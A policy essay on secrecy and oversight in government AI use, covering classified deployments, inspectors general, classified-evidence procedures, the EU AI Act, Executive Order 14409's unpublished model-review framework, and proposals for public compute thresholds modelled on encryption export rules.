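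The classification order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't classify a company's model merely because it is dangerous. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a proposal to classify some AI research. The paper concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms some protection without ruling out regulation, and that policymakers would also have to comply with administrative law.

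Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely enforce this rule, because they would have to see the information to know that an official had broken it.

### When the supplier can't see its own model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut off a customer. It loses most of this control when the customer runs the model on an isolated network. The company gets no logs unless the customer sends them, so it may never hear about a fault. Some of its employees may hold clearances and work on site, but the customer decides what they see, and they can't discuss it with uncleared colleagues.

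The company can still write limits into the contract, but it can't easily check whether the customer respects them. If the contract rules out domestic surveillance, for example, the company has to trust the agency to comply. Limits that the company trains into the model are more durable because they are part of the weights, although a customer that can retrain the model may be able to remove them.

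*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a legal and political fight between the Defense Department and Anthropic that began in February 2026. The think tank, a critic of President Trump, says the government punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate its contract to provide AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for such services the next day. The administration has since gone to federal court over its attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

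The government also has a legitimate worry that a supplier able to watch how an army uses its model could be a source of leaks, and that one able to switch the model off could do so during a war. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the government's insistence, in a memo, that no supplier should be able to cut off American access to a model. It adds that Washington then made Anthropic cut off allied governments' access.

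On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, directing national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agencies must also ensure that these systems are reliable, controllable and lawful. If the supplier can't see how the systems behave, someone with a security clearance has to check them.

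### Who can look inside

Four groups can examine classified systems in the United States, with very different powers:

| Who | What they can compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments | Records from their own department; documents and data from contractors, by subpoena | They can recommend changes but not order them, and a department head can block some inquiries |
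| Congressional committees, especially those for intelligence and the armed services | Documents and testimony, by subpoena; they can also press Congress to withhold money | The executive may resist, and members can't freely repeat what they learn |
| Courts | Secret documents, which a judge can read in private | They need a case to decide, and judges often defer to officials on national security |
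| Cleared outside experts | Nothing | The agency invites them, sets their task and usually reviews what they want to publish |

An inspector general is probably best placed to test a classified model's explanations. Suppose an intelligence agency says its model flagged a container because of an intercepted call. The inspector's staff could run a frozen copy of the model on the same file without the call. If the model still flags the container, the call wasn't needed for the flag, and the agency's explanation may be false or incomplete. The inspector could report this to Congress without telling the public that the call existed.

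The Secretary of Defense can stop the department's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry into intelligence or sensitive operational plans if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days that the Secretary has used this power. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Defense Department's.

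Courts have long had a way to explain evidence without revealing its source. Suppose officers open the flagged container, find weapons and charge the importer. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them replace a secret document with a summary. The importer might learn that intelligence linked the sender to earlier smuggling, but not that the intelligence came from a phone call. The summary must give him substantially the same ability to defend himself as the original would. If the judge orders disclosure and the government refuses, she can dismiss the charges.

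This procedure works well for documents, because the judge can compare the summary with the original. With a model, she might also need a cleared expert to determine whether the call affected the output. The government is in a stronger position in civil cases, where it can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence altogether. A trader who sues because the model keeps flagging his containers could lose for lack of evidence, even if the flags are wrong.

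The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. A company that sells one model to both banks and an army still has to follow the Act for its civilian business, but an army that buys the model only for military work doesn't have to comply.

Police and border authorities don't get this exemption, but the Act still protects their secrets. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, these authorities will register such systems in a non-public part of the EU database. If they develop a system themselves, its technical documentation will stay on their premises, and only inspectors with suitable clearance may read it. Governments could use the same arrangement for many national-security systems. It is missing there more because member states insist on keeping control of national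 security than because of any technical obstacle.

### Executive Order 14409

The American government reviews new commercial models under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine their most capable models early.

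The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA share the work, in consultation with the White House and the standards institute NIST. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has the most important role because its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The order does not specify how much longer ordinary customers may have to wait.

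The order also says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. It adds that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

The order promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property but doesn't say what kind of access the government will have. It also doesn't explain how the NSA could keep its test questions from a developer while the developer keeps its weights from the NSA. A secure enclave might satisfy both sides.

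In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to the plan a month before the order appeared. She argued that a review by intelligence agencies, designed with the companies under review, would not be independent. She also wanted evaluators to examine matters such as privacy, which security agencies might neglect. Independent researchers can examine those matters once a model is on sale, but they can't easily match the NSA's knowledge of how states carry out cyberattacks.

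### The unpublished framework

The administration said it finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

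Officials have said little publicly about the reasons for the secrecy, but readers can infer two possible ones from the order. Foreign governments might learn from a detailed framework which hacking skills the NSA looks for, or a developer might use it to design a model that stays just below the limit. Companies may also have asked for confidentiality before agreeing to share their models.

Both reasons could justify blacking out some passages, but neither explains why the public can't know how long a review may last or how a developer can appeal. The order classifies the testing process but doesn't require the framework to be secret. If officials showed the framework to company employees without clearances, the pages they showed shouldn't have contained anything classified.

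In September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They accepted that the government may have good reason to withhold some parts, but argued that it has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market. Small developers can't plan for a review if they don't know what triggers one.

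Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit filed against four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy wants the full framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. It says in its complaint that the records are urgent because Congress was about to decide whether to renew legal protections that the government says are required for a related programme, GOLD EAGLE. The judge can read the framework in private and decide whether the law allows the agencies to withhold it. If the framework isn't classified, the agencies will need another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets.

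Critics also dispute that the framework is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start with a limited release. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system.

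These events show that the government can put heavy pressure on developers, but they don't show what the framework requires, because they happened before officials finished it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it also imagines a president giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders can't rule out favouritism if they know neither the criteria nor the full list of partners.

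The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' analysis, so the two don't count as separate assessments. Three days later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without being told to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the advice as quite specific, down to which network connections to restrict, so the agencies involved in the framework can evidently publish useful security guidance when they choose to.

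CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a 3 December White House statement about a separate, voluntary accord with six technology companies. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but the report doesn't mention publication of the framework. Auditors hired under the accord would have no right to see the NSA's tests.

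### Public thresholds with secret tests

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She suggests that the government publish the threshold that triggers a review and keep its test methods classified. She cites export control as a precedent. There, the government has published limits for decades, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

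In the 1990s, American companies could export mass-market encryption software fairly freely if its keys had no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a machine that tried a billion a second would need at most 18 minutes to find it. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would take the same machine up to 2.3 years. Exporters could tell which rule applied from the number of bits alone, so the NSA could keep its code-breaking methods secret.

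Publishing the limit also allowed outsiders to show that it was too low. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, after years of pressure from companies and researchers. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers into using weak keys left over from the export rules. If the limit had been secret, customers might not have known that their software was deliberately weak.

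For AI, the closest equivalent to key length is training compute, the number of calculations used in training. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold that De Mooy says earlier American rules used. The developer can make this estimate before training begins.

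Compute measures danger less directly than key length measures the strength of a cipher. De Mooy notes that developers can stay just below a compute limit, that better algorithms achieve more with the same compute, and that further training can add abilities with little extra compute. She therefore treats compute as a first screen and also wants tests for dangerous abilities.

A threshold based on ability would be closer to the real risk, but developers couldn't tell from a model's design whether it meets the threshold. Suppose the published rule covers any model that can break into at least half of simulated company networks without help. A developer builds 25 such networks, and its model breaks into 11, or 44%. With so few networks, the estimate is typically off by about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above half. Using 400 networks would cut the error to about 2.5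 points. But the NSA's secret networks might be easier to attack than the developer's, and testing on more of the developer's own networks wouldn't reveal that.

The encryption precedent therefore supports a public compute screen better than a public ability threshold. With encryption, the secret methods helped officials choose the limit, and anyone could then apply it. With an ability threshold, the secret test would decide each case. The compromise is still an improvement on a wholly secret framework, because it would tell developers what kind of ability to measure. It would also let outsiders check some claims:

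| Claim | What outsiders could check | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model exceeded the compute limit | A rough estimate from its size and training data, if the developer publishes them | The developer's exact figures |
| The review ended on time | The start and end dates, if the government publishes them | That no informal review began earlier |
| Early access went to suitable organisations | The list, compared with published criteria | Any secret reasons for exceptions |
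| Two rival models faced the same test | Nothing | The NSA |
| The test measures hacking ability well | Little, unless public tests of the same model give similar results | The NSA and its advisers |
| The NSA reported the true result | Nothing | The NSA |

People with clearances could check the last three claims. Before reviewing any models, the NSA could publish a hash of its test and scoring method. An inspector general could later confirm that the NSA tested two rivals with the version matching that hash, and a cleared expert could rerun the test on a frozen copy of each model. The NSA could also declassify old tests that didn't describe unfixed security flaws, so that other specialists could judge them.

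De Mooy also wants developers to receive a written explanation of the result, with redactions only where national security requires them, and a right of appeal to another authority. If time runs out, she wants the developer to be free to release the model unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop it. Some encryption exporters already have a similar right. They can usually ship a product 30 days after submitting a description of it, unless the government puts the request on hold.

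A fair test won't help much if officials lack a proper legal basis for acting on the result. War on the Rocks treats the two as separate problems and proposes that Congress create both a review body and a narrow emergency power to restrict models, with written decisions, strict time limits and judicial review. The proposal would help officials handle a model that really is too dangerous to release, which would otherwise be harder under De Mooy's default of release.

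Public thresholds wouldn't reveal anything about models that an agency trains on its own secrets, because nobody plans to release those. De Mooy's other proposal, annual unclassified statistics, could be adapted to these models. American intelligence agencies have published yearly figures on some kinds of surveillance since 2014 without naming the targets. They could also publish how many classified models they use for decisions about people, how many an inspector general has tested and how many failed. The public would have to trust the inspector's judgement of each model, but Congress could at least see if nobody had tested any.
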